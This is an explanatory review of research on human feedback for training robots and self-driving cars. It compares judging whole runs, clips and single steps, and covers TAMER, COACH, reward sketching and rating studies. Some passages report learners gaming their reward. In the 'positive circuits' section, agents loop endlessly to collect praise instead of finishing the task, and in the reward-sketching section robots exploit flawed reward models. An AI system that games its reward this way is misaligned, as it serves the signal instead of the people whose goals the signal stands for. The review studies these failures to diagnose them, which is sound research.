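# Judging whole runs or single steps: human feedback for training robots and self-driving cars

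## The claim that whole runs are easier to judge than single steps

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that measures how well it acted, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. In a video game, the program can use the game's score. A robot that folds laundry or a car in traffic has no built-in score, so somebody has to either write a rule that produces the numbers or watch the machine and rate it. Anyone who chooses ratings has to decide whether a person should judge every action, a short stretch of behaviour, or the whole attempt.

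Many researchers hold that whole runs are easier to judge than single steps. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) write that in applications such as self-driving cars and robotics, it is easier to evaluate whether a complete run was "good" or "bad" than to provide a reward at each step. Their example is a robot learning to fold a pile of clothes. It is unclear how to design a reward that would help it learn, but it is fairly easy to check at the end whether the clothes are properly folded.

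Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, had already made this argument for driving. The standard method would need a numerical score for every combination of situation and action that the car passes through. A person asked for all these scores might refuse because of the "Sisyphean nature of this task", or might take too long for the algorithm's designer. They therefore ask for one score for the whole drive.

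Later papers repeat the argument with small changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) applies it to driving and to stacking books on a shelf. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of folding clothes again, and adds that anyone who scores a car's actions one by one has to weigh safety, comfort and efficiency each time.

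### The basic terms, on a 30-second drive

If a car's software makes ten decisions a second, a 30-second drive has 300 steps, one for each decision. At each step, the system observes a state, such as its own speed and the positions of the cars around it, and takes an action, such as steering, braking or accelerating. The whole drive is an episode, and the recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Any continuous part of the trajectory, such as five seconds (50 steps), is a segment or clip. Training changes the policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state.

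A reward function r gives a number to each state s and action a. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode:

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s₃₀₀, a₃₀₀)

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the general form of the return, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

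A person who stands in for the reward function has to give 300 numbers for this drive, one for each decision. With an episode label, the person gives a single number that judges the whole drive. If that number is low, the learner has to work out which of the 300 decisions was at fault, because the label doesn't identify it. This problem is called credit assignment.

The example also makes the claim look slightly stronger than it is, because its steps are so short. A person can hardly judge a tenth of a second of steering. If a robot made one decision every few seconds, such as "pick up the left sleeve", each step would be much easier to judge. The difficulty of per-step feedback therefore depends on how long a step lasts, which the papers quoted above do not specify.

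### Four claims in one

The statement that whole runs are easier to judge runs together at least four claims, and a study could test each of them separately:

1. An episode label costs a person less effort than per-step feedback.
2. Episode labels are more consistent, in that the same person would give the same answer again and other people would agree.
3. People can recognise a good result without knowing what each action contributed to it.
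4. The learner can still recover from the labels what it needs in order to act well.

Scoring a whole drive takes much less time than scoring each of its steps. Suppose a score takes three seconds to give. Scoring all 300 steps of the drive then takes 15 minutes, while watching the drive once and giving one score takes about 33 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues add that if human rewards feed directly into the learning loop, the learner needs each one immediately and has to wait until it comes. But a developer cares about the total labour that goes into a finished policy, which also depends on how many drives the learner needs. In this example, whole-drive scoring saves no labour if it requires more than about 27 times as many drives. Per-step feedback also need not mean filling in a separate form for each step. Work on TAMER, a method in which a person rewards an agent while watching it act,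 started from the opposite view of what people find easy.

Feedback can be quick to give and still be inconsistent. Kaufmann and colleagues regard numerical rewards for single states and actions as hard to give consistently. Efroni and colleagues' second example is a user interface with several stages. The more often the designers ask users to rate it, the less patient the users become, and the more negative their ratings may turn. Because asking for ratings can change them, there is reason to ask less often even when the users' time is not a concern.

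Long runs have their own source of inconsistency, though. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework for classifying human feedback, uses the term "partial coverage" for cases where a person evaluates an entire episode but is really judging one salient part of it. Two passengers could agree about every moment of the 30-second drive and still give it different marks, because one is thinking of the hard braking and the other of the smooth merge. The argument from several criteria is also weaker than it looks, because a person giving one verdict on the drive still has to trade safety against comfort and efficiency, and must decide how far a comfortable second half makes up for a risky first half.

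The claim that people can recognise a good result is most convincing for tasks like doing laundry or shelving books, where the rater can judge the finished work at a glance without watching the run. Driving is different because a car can reach its destination after running a red light on the way, so the rater has to follow the whole drive and form an overall view of it. Evidence that people are good at checking finished tasks would therefore not apply to rating drives without further argument, although the literature tends to mention robots and cars together.

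The laundry example has a second problem. Chatterji and colleagues contrast checking the finished pile with designing a reward signal, and Elahi and colleagues contrast judging success at the end with defining a precise reward. Both contrasts concern an engineer who has to write a rule in advance, so they do not show that a person watching the robot would struggle to judge its actions. Someone who could never write down a formula for good folding may see at once that dropping the sleeve was a mistake.

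Whole-run judgements do have an advantage that has little to do with ease. Elahi and colleagues point out that a judgement of the entire trajectory can take history into account, which a reward for the present state and action alone cannot do unless the state includes a record of the past. For example, if a car changes lanes six times in 30 seconds, each lane change may be faultless even though the drive as a whole is ridiculous.

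A score for a whole run makes it hard for the learner to tell which steps were responsible. The score for the 300-step drive gives only the sum of 300 step rewards. A return of −1 could come from a reward of −1 for a hard brake at step 120 and zero everywhere else, or from −1/300 at every step. Efroni and colleagues, who define a trajectory's score as this sum, note that one cannot in general recover the step rewards from it. Comparisons have the same problem. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes how, for two trajectories and a person's preference between them, many reward functions give the preferred trajectory the higher return but distribute the reward wrongly within it. Such a function agrees with the person on the runs already judged but can be wrong about new ones. The problem grows with length, and Liu and colleagues concede that one signal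 for a long trajectory may carry little information about which parts helped and which did harm.

A learner can work out which steps matter by comparing many runs. Hard braking occurs in some drives and not in others, so over many drives the scores will differ accordingly. Efroni and colleagues and Chatterji and colleagues both prove that learning from one label per episode can succeed under certain assumptions about where the labels come from. Those assumptions idealize the rater. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, the learner receives the exact sum of the step rewards, which vary at random, but the person adds no error. In the model of Chatterji and colleagues, the verdict is partly random, but the probability of "good" follows one fixed formula from the features of the run. Neither model accounts for a rater who gets tired, forgets how the drive began, or becomes stricter over the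 afternoon.

None of these papers tests its claims about people, which appear only as motivation in a few sentences of the introduction. In the one experiment by Chatterji and colleagues, an agent has 30 steps to reach a goal on a grid of 10 by 15 points. A programmed rule gives it 1 if it spends the last three steps at the goal or next to it, and 0 otherwise. This is a laundry-type task, where only the end of the run counts. Elahi and colleagues also use simulated grid worlds. Because a programmed rule provides the labels, experiments of this kind can't test whether judging whole runs saves people effort or makes their labels more consistent. They can inform only the claim about what the learner recovers. The theorems hold whether or not people find episode labels easy, but the introductions give developers no evidence for deciding what to ask of paid raters.

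### How much behaviour, and what kind of answer

Chatterji and colleagues compare a good-or-bad verdict on a whole run with a reward signal at each step. These differ in both how much behaviour one judgement covers and what form the judgement takes. If raters preferred the verdict on the run, that might be because they like judging whole runs, or only because they like saying "good" or "bad" better than choosing a number.

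*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* separates how much behaviour a person judges from how they judge it. One dimension is the stretch of time the feedback covers, from a single state through segments and episodes to the agent's behaviour in general. Other dimensions record whether the person judges one thing by itself or compares several, and how many answers are available. In the paper's example, the owner of a household robot might mark single actions as correct in an app, praise the way it folded something, or remark that today's folding was better than last week's. The last remark covers a whole episode and is also a comparison, but neither property implies the other.

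For the 30-second drive the possibilities look like this:

| Behaviour judged | Good or bad | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Was this braking command right? | Rate this braking command from 1 to 5 | Was it better to brake or to steer here? |
| A five-second clip | Did the car cross the junction properly? | Rate the crossing from 1 to 5 | Which of these two crossings was better? |
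| The whole drive | Was the drive acceptable? | Rate the drive from 1 to 5 | Which of these two drives was better? |

A clean test of feedback granularity, meaning how much behaviour one judgement covers, keeps the form of feedback the same. Many studies change both at once, for instance by moving from scores for steps to comparisons of clips, so their results mix the two effects. The form also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a person judging one item by itself has no reference point, which makes it very hard to stay consistent, whereas a comparison provides one if the two items are comparable.

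Interventions do not fit the table well. A safety driver's feedback is simple in form, because the driver either takes the wheel or does not. But a driver who takes over at step 120 may be reacting to bad behaviour that began several seconds earlier.

Elahi and colleagues are a useful case because they change only the form of the feedback. People still judge the whole episode, but they give a score on several levels instead of a good-or-bad verdict. Elahi and colleagues argue that these scores give the learner richer information. They also assert that the scores are easier for people to provide, but they do not test this or say clearly what the scores are easier than. By contrast, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that fewer possible answers might make people's choices more consistent.

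### The rival claim for segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, agree that single actions are hard to score, and give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. But they hold that segments are easier and more efficient to evaluate than either single steps or whole trajectories, because annotators can concentrate on one piece of behaviour at a time, such as passing through an intersection, reversing or parking. Shie Mannor co-wrote this paper and those by Efroni and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so the case for segments comes partly from the same people as the case for whole runs.

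If they are right, judging gets easier as the stretch of behaviour grows from a tenth of a second to a complete manoeuvre, and harder again beyond that. This seems plausible for driving. One junction is easier to judge than an hour in city traffic, which includes dozens of junctions, most of which the rater will have half forgotten. "Whole run" would then be too loose a category to tell us whether whole runs are easier to judge than single steps, since a 30-second episode may be a single manoeuvre.

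Du and colleagues have no more evidence from people than the papers they disagree with. Their experiments use artificial decision problems with three or nine states, and a computer generates the feedback. Their examples, parking and reversing, have a natural beginning and end, but their model cuts every episode into segments of equal length. If the 30-second drive is cut into six equal clips, one cut may well fall in the middle of a left turn and split the turn between two clips. Liu and colleagues later allow unequal segments, but they study which division helps the learner, and in their analysis equal segments do best. Raters, though, might well prefer cuts between manoeuvres.

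## Studies in which people reward a robot or agent moment by moment

The arguments for judging whole runs and for judging segments are both based on the assumption that people struggle to judge single actions, not on studies of people trying to do it. Such studies exist. Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have asked people to reward or punish robots and software agents while they act. A method from 2009 was built on the view that per-step feedback makes learning easier, because a person who watches closely can do much of the credit assignment in their head.

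### An attentive trainer and a late key press

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes this difficulty by thinking ahead to an action's consequences and reacting almost at once. For example, if a car drifts into the wrong lane before an exit, the trainer can press the disapproval key without waiting for the car to miss the exit. The key press is then a full judgement of the action, given after a short delay.

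Trainers give feedback when they want to, and TAMER learns nothing from silence, because a silent trainer may be distracted or satisfied. Knox and Stone add that people can often tell good behaviour from bad even when they cannot demonstrate the task or explain what went wrong. Supporters of episode labels make much the same argument for judging whole runs.

The trainer's delay in responding still matters, because a car that makes ten decisions a second takes several more actions before the trainer presses the key. TAMER handles this delay in three stages.

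First, it spreads the key press over recent steps. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer meant one particular step, and they describe the uncertain reaction time x by a probability density f(x). If a step began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it, its share of the credit is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero below 0.2 seconds because they assumed nobody reacts faster. In one experiment, they gave every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds the same probability. On the 30-second drive, that rule would give each of the four steps in this interval a quarter of the credit.

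Second, TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for any state and action. In the simplest version, a list of numbers φ describes each step, and the prediction is a weighted sum w·φ. When a key press of value h arrives, the program averages the descriptions of the recent steps, using their credit shares as weights, to get φ̄. It then corrects the model's weights by a small fraction α of the error:

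w ← w + α (h − w·φ̄) φ̄

Third, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not count feedback it expects later, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Looking ahead would be redundant if the trainer has already done so.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Each action placed one piece, and the actions came slowly enough for trainers to judge each one separately. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. One of the other learning programs listed by Knox and Stone cleared 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Others scored far higher with more practice, including a genetic algorithm that cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. The human-trained agents therefore learned quickly at first but were not especially skilled, even by 2009 standards. Most trainers stopped giving feedback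 by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

The second task, Mountain Car, tested the delay model. A simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds. Agents trained by 19 people had better total performance over 20 episodes than two versions of a standard learning program, though one version had caught up after about five episodes. Trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

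Both experiments compare human feedback with the task's own score, and neither includes trainers who rated each game as a whole. They show that people can give useful per-step feedback, but not that it takes less work than rating whole games. The games also suit TAMER's premise, because everything that matters is visible on the screen. Knox and Stone leave open what to do when behaviour is hidden or its results come late. Both are common in traffic. For example, a car that cuts in may cause hard braking three vehicles behind it, which its passenger is unlikely to see.

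### Praise that an agent can collect forever

An agent that never looks ahead is unusual in reinforcement learning. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested agents that treat the predicted key presses as step rewards r(s, a) and plan ahead to collect as much reward as possible. They found that this often fails because people give more praise than punishment.

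Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more positive than negative reward.

Suppose that a passenger praises a car for driving smoothly and that the episode ends when the car parks. The car can keep collecting praise by circling the block smoothly forever, and it gives up all future praise if it parks. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. With a discount factor of 1, the endless loop has an infinite return, so no reward for parking can outweigh it. A lower discount factor makes the return finite, but it can still be large. If the loop earns 0.5 per step on average and the discount factor is 0.99, its return is 0.5 /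 (1 − 0.99) = 50, and the route to the parking space has to earn more than that.

Knox and Stone looked for loops of moves that earn a positive total reward in a grid world with 30 cells, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal 19 moves away. They recruited people online and randomly assigned them to train learners with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Learners with higher discount factors, which give more weight to future praise, reached the goal less often. After training, 35 of the 42 fitted reward models contained at least one such loop. Some trainers noticed that praise had stopped helping, and one reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

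Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the episode, and rewards after the restart still counted towards earlier actions. Reaching the goal no longer stopped the robot from receiving further praise, and learners with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 now performed about equally well.

The learners that looked ahead had also learned something about the goal. Of the 19 agents that learned the task with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells off the usual path. When Knox and Stone blocked the path, 9 of these 19 found a detour, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. TAMER's short-sightedness is a drawback because its trainers teach approved moves and have to teach new ones when the surroundings change.

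Restarting at the goal does not fully solve the problem. The grid was small enough for the program to update its estimates for every cell many times per move. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated cells near the robot, as learners in larger tasks often must, performance dropped even with the restart. They suspect that praise raised the estimates for familiar cells so much that the robot stayed among them.

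A person's praise for a step is therefore a poor substitute for the step reward in the formula for the return. A passenger might rightly praise each lap a car makes around the block, but would be unlikely to approve of the whole drive if the car never parked.

### What one key press means

Praise also depends on what the agent did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each move, participants set a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

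The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes, some participants saw it walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it take the best route. In the third episode, everyone saw it take the detour. The same first step in that episode received an average reward of 9.8 from people who had seen the dog walk through the squares, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. Participants seem to have judged whether the dog was improving.

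MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once the agent has learned to take the best one. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent takes it more consistently, which would explain why trainers stop praising behaviour that the agent has mastered.

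MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses feedback directly to change the policy. Praise makes recent actions more likely, punishment makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. TAMER instead treats each key press as a measurement of what an action is worth, so praise can make an action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it started moving. One reward was less than the model had predicted, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for moving.

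The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three of them and failed at the two that required combining simpler skills. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used strategies that suited COACH.

In this experiment, the trainer could also use the same controller to judge either a single moment or something close to an entire run. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer could give +1, −1 or +4. With +1 or −1, the credit given to earlier actions halved for about every half second further back in time. With +4, it halved for every four minutes or almost that, which is longer than a whole training session. The trainer used +4 after leading the robot to the cylinder with the ball as a lure, to reinforce the whole approach.

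Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, distinguish three things that a trainer might mean by a key press. Suppose a car that usually brakes far too late before junctions brakes a little earlier today, but still too late for comfort:

- Reward feedback describes the immediate result. The passenger felt a jolt, so it is negative.
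- Policy feedback records whether the action was the one the trainer wanted. It was not, so the feedback is 0 instead of 1.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the car's usual behaviour. The car has improved, so it is positive.

A learner that mistakes one kind of feedback for another may learn the wrong thing even when the person answers honestly. Shah and colleagues show that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. They propose a variant that gives less weight to feedback given later in an episode, and prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

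The proofs assume perfectly consistent trainers. The proof for policy feedback also assumes that a learner which always acts correctly can receive 1 at every step forever, which is false for tasks that end. If the episode stops at a goal 19 moves away and the discount factor is 0.99, correct behaviour receives a discounted total of only about 17.4. An agent that keeps stepping forward for a 1 and back for a 0 receives about 50.3, so even a trainer who never praises a wrong move can create a positive circuit.

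### Good movements in a failed run

TAMER relies on trainers to consider where an action leads. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that people asked for a rating may not consider this. The study compared ratings from 0 to 100 with estimates of progress (the percentage of the task that the robot had completed), both of which people gave repeatedly during a run.

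In their main online study, people watched recordings of a robot making tea, a six-part task that included picking up objects, pouring and stirring. One group of 18 people gave ratings and another 18 estimated progress. Both groups watched the same five runs in the same order and gave 15 answers per run, or 20 for the run in which the robot went back to correct a mistake. The table shows the average answers at the last step, with interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the answers) in brackets.

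| Run | What happened | Progress estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The robot did everything correctly | 91.5 (2.75) | 95.1 (0.75) |
| Imperfect | It dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it carefully, but completed the task | 89.0 (15.0) | 62.7 (43.75) |
| Unaware | It failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without one | 61.3 (21.25) | 23.1 (50.0) |
| Corrected | It began stirring without the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 (8.25) | 82.0 (23.75) |
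| Failure | It dropped the cup at the beginning | 23.4 (17.5) | 91.0 (10.0) |

In the failed run, the robot completed only one of the six parts. Yet its last rating was 91.0, which did not differ significantly from the 95.1 for the perfect run. People probably rated the movement they were watching, which was fine in itself but pointless without the cup. A learner that used the last rating to score the whole run would count this failure as a success. The progress estimate of 23.4 clearly shows that the run failed.

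This result counts against the idea that every local rating includes an action's long-term effects, though not decisively. Yu and colleagues' participants watched recordings rather than training a robot, while Knox and Stone's trainers knew the score they were supposed to raise and saw the agent respond. Some of the ratings also varied widely, possibly because at the end of the imperfect run some people rated the latest movement while others still marked the robot down for dropping the cup.

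Progress estimates varied less between people than ratings did, but the gap was less uniform across runs than Yu and colleagues' summary implies. Averaged over all steps, the standard deviation between people was 15.6 for progress and 28.3 for ratings in the failed run, and 16.1 and 22.5, respectively, in the imperfect run. Progress estimates also varied less in the unaware and corrected runs, but those differences fell just short of statistical significance.

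In another online study, Yu and colleagues measured effort. Two groups of 20 people judged three short tasks, giving ten answers for each, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Workload did not differ significantly between progress estimates and ratings. The average time was 22 minutes 3 seconds for progress estimates and 23 minutes 10 seconds for ratings. With groups this small, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Because everyone answered many times per run, the study did not test whether one verdict at the end would have been less work.

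Yu and colleagues also took a robot arm to the lobby of a university building, where 40 passers-by steered it to put a topping on ice cream. Each person then watched a replay that stopped ten times and gave a rating and a progress estimate at each stop. The final progress estimates averaged 98.8 for the 34 successful attempts and were below 90 for all six failures. The standard deviation between people was 11.6 for progress and 25.5 for ratings. One participant noticed a bad grip, moved the arm back to the start and tried again, and their progress estimates fell with the restart and rose with the second try.

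People give progress estimates moment by moment, but each estimate covers all progress so far. The last estimate can label the whole episode, and the changes between estimates show where the robot advanced or fell back. Rewarding these changes would also prevent positive circuits, provided that people give the same state the same estimate each time. The changes over a run add up to the final estimate minus the first, so a loop that returns to its starting state would earn nothing. Yu and colleagues did not train a robot on their labels, so they did not test this.

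Progress is a weak measure of how the robot did the job. Dropping the cup onto the table hardly lowered the progress estimate. That may be acceptable for tea, but it is a problem for driving, because a car that runs a red light gets no less close to its destination than one that stops.

### Ordering moments instead of scoring them

Robot developers at Google's DeepMind had already used progress judgements for training. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues describe a method they call reward sketching. A person moves through a video of an episode and draws a curve that rises as the robot gets closer to completing the task. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute.

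At that speed, 300 frames a minute, labelling the 300 steps of the 30-second drive takes one minute instead of 15. A single score for the whole drive would then save labour only if the learner needed fewer than about twice as many drives, instead of 27 times as many. By contrast, participants in Yu and colleagues' workload study took about 44 seconds per answer, including the time spent watching. How long per-step feedback takes depends heavily on the tool used to give it.

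Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better, but often used different parts of the scale. One person might draw a half-finished task at 0.4 and another at 0.6. The reward model is therefore trained on comparisons between frames from the same episode, not on the drawn values themselves. If one frame is at least 0.2 higher than another on the sketch, training pushes the model to predict a reward at least 0.1 higher for that frame. A second rule trains the model to recognize frames that show a completed task.

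For a block-stacking task, annotators sketched rewards for 1,201 episodes. A model fitted to these sketches then assigned rewards to a much larger archive of recordings, and a robot arm learned from those recordings. It stacked ordinary blocks in 60% of trials and lifted them in 80%, with ten starting positions for each test. In a separate experiment, a robot learned within eight hours to insert a USB key with a success rate above 80%, using 100 annotated demonstrations and about 65 further sketches.

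Early reward models sometimes gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour, which the robots then exploited. Annotators had to sketch examples of the mistake so that the developers could retrain the model, usually for two or three rounds. Cabi and colleagues did not train a robot on whole-episode labels for comparison. They warn that sketching would be hard for tasks in which speed matters or movements repeat, such as walking. This warning applies to driving, where speed matters.

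People who rate an agent live cannot pause and go back as they could with a recording, and their standards may shift as they watch. Ji and Chen (2025) studied this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using ratings from an earlier project, GUIDE. In that project, 50 people watched agents learn three simulated games and rated them continuously on a scale from −1 to 1 for five or ten minutes. In examples from one participant, nearly identical clips from different times received very different ratings. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to succeed, which fits the experiment with the virtual dog, but their plots alone cannot rule out inattention.

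They therefore turn the ratings into comparisons. Within a window of ten ratings, or five seconds, they pair every clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. A reward model then learns to score preferred clips higher. The raters don't have to compare clips or give extra feedback. The study isolates the effect of the form of feedback unusually well, because the people, the clips and the original ratings all stay the same.

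After the raters stopped giving feedback, the agents kept learning from the fitted reward models. For the 15 raters who scored highest on cognitive tests, reward models trained on comparisons led to better agents in all three games than models trained to predict the ratings directly. When Ji and Chen dropped the five-second window and compared clips from anywhere in the session, agents did worse, which supports the idea that a person's ratings are comparable only over short periods.

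With all 50 raters, however, the comparison method did slightly worse than direct prediction in one game, where the agent searches for treasure. Ji and Chen got the best results by fitting a separate model to each rater and having all 50 models vote on every pair. In two of the games, agents trained this way beat agents trained on rewards that experts had designed. A developer with only one trainer, such as the owner of a household robot, cannot combine votes from many raters.

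Live feedback can also be useful without training anything. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave users a tablet with one button to press when a service robot made a mistake. Pressing it made the robot reconsider its plan. On five-point scales, ratings improved by 0.5 points for how unexpected the robot's behaviour was and by 0.9 points for how anxious it made people. The user only has to notice that something is wrong, not decide how bad it is or which step caused it.

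## Studies in which people rate or compare clips and whole runs

People judging a recording can rewatch it and see how a movement turned out before answering. Researchers who use recordings usually show people two and ask which is better. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), comparisons are popular because researchers assume that people find them easier than giving absolute scores.

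### Good-or-bad ratings against comparisons

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 20 people who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots. Seven trained Cheetah, a running robot, to move right as fast as possible, seven trained a swimming robot, and six trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do a backflip.

Each person did two 30-minute sessions in random order. In one, they watched clips of one or two seconds one at a time and rated each as good or bad. In the other, they watched clips in pairs and chose the better one. The robot learned from their answers during the session and kept training after they had left. Clips were the same length in both sessions, so the study isolates the effect of rating versus comparing fairly well.

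People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, or one rating every 4.3 seconds and one comparison every 6.9 seconds. The gap was largest for Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. White and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier to give. But much of the extra time may have been spent watching a second clip, since comparisons took about 3.5 seconds per clip, less than a rating took.

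The questionnaire after each session resembled the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload measure covering mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Participants found comparisons more demanding than ratings and felt more insecure and discouraged while giving them. They also thought they did better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. White and colleagues report medians and quartiles for these answers but no significance tests.

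For Cheetah and the swimmer, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Results varied widely between participants. One person's Cheetah ratings led to a final reward below −10, while every other Cheetah run ended above zero, usually above 20. White and colleagues also show averages for the three best participants in each task, where ratings did clearly better, but these are weak evidence about ordinary raters because the participants were picked by their results.

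### Eight raters who chose their own scales

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people decide how many grades to use. Of the eight participants, seven had a background in computing. Seven people rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm that has to move its tip to a target and keep it there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a simulated robot that this time had to hop forward without falling. Participants could replay or skip a clip, and could add a lower grade if a clip was worse than any they had seen before. They rated 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper, and the researchers drew 100 ratings per person for each task to use in training.

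An episode of Reacher lasts 50 steps, so each clip showed a complete episode and each rating applied to the whole episode. Hopper's episodes can last 1,000 steps, and its clips showed at most 200. Kharyal and colleagues chose this limit because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour, while much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder by making credit assignment harder. The instructions to raters suggest why 50 steps were too few. Raters were supposed to count several hops in a row as better than one, and a clip that ends before the second hop cannot show the difference. White and colleagues had used 50-step clips for Hopper, but their raters were looking for a backflip, which is a single movement.

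After rating, participants filled in the NASA-TLX on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high):

| Question | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.38 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 | 0.76 |
| Effort | 2.29 | 0.76 |
| Insecurity | 1.29 | 0.49 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 | 0.69 |
| Overall workload | 2.05 | 0.53 |

These people found the work light but were only moderately sure they had done it well. Only five people were left to answer the questionnaire, because the researchers introduced it after the first three participants had finished. The averages for the six individual questions are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven completed forms, perhaps because some of the five filled in one for each task. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so the scores cannot show that ratings are less work than comparisons. The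 scores also combine Reacher's whole episodes with Hopper's clips, so they cannot show any difference in workload between the two.

Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, with an average of 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper. Some used a grade for only one clip. Participants often gave different grades to clips that the task's built-in reward function scored about equally. Kharyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that human ratings reflect preferences that the built-in reward does not measure. The participants could also have been inconsistent, but we can't tell without repeated ratings of the same clip.

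The labels were still useful for learning. Kharyal and colleagues trained robots on the same ratings with two methods. Their own method learns from the order of the grades, while an older one by White and colleagues also assumes that clips with the same grade have similar returns. In Hopper, the average final return was 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the older one. In Reacher, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, the figures were −27.7 and −44.6. How useful the ratings are therefore depends heavily on what the learning method assumes about the scale.

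### How far people agree with themselves and with others

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same pair of runs twice. They asked 42 people to compare whole runs, each at most eight seconds long, in which a simulated robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin. Every run succeeded, so people had to judge how well the robot did the job. Each person compared 105 pairs and then, without being told, saw ten of them again at intervals.

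Half of the participants compared two videos on an ordinary screen, and they gave the same answer to 79% of the repeated pairs. The other half used a system that pointed out unusual features, offered shortcuts to moments such as collisions, started with clearly different pairs and commented on people's consistency. They gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs but were slower, at about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. The two groups did not differ significantly in how mentally challenging they found the task or how confident they were in their labels. Because the system combined several aids, the study does not show which of them helped.

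How much people agree depends on what they are judging. In *RoboGrade* (2026), a study of how to score robot runs, two annotators independently compared pairs of runs and agreed 88% of the time. Annotators for *AlignDiff* (2023), a method for customising how a simulated robot moves, agreed well on concrete attributes of movement but less on "humanness", which they judged by different criteria.

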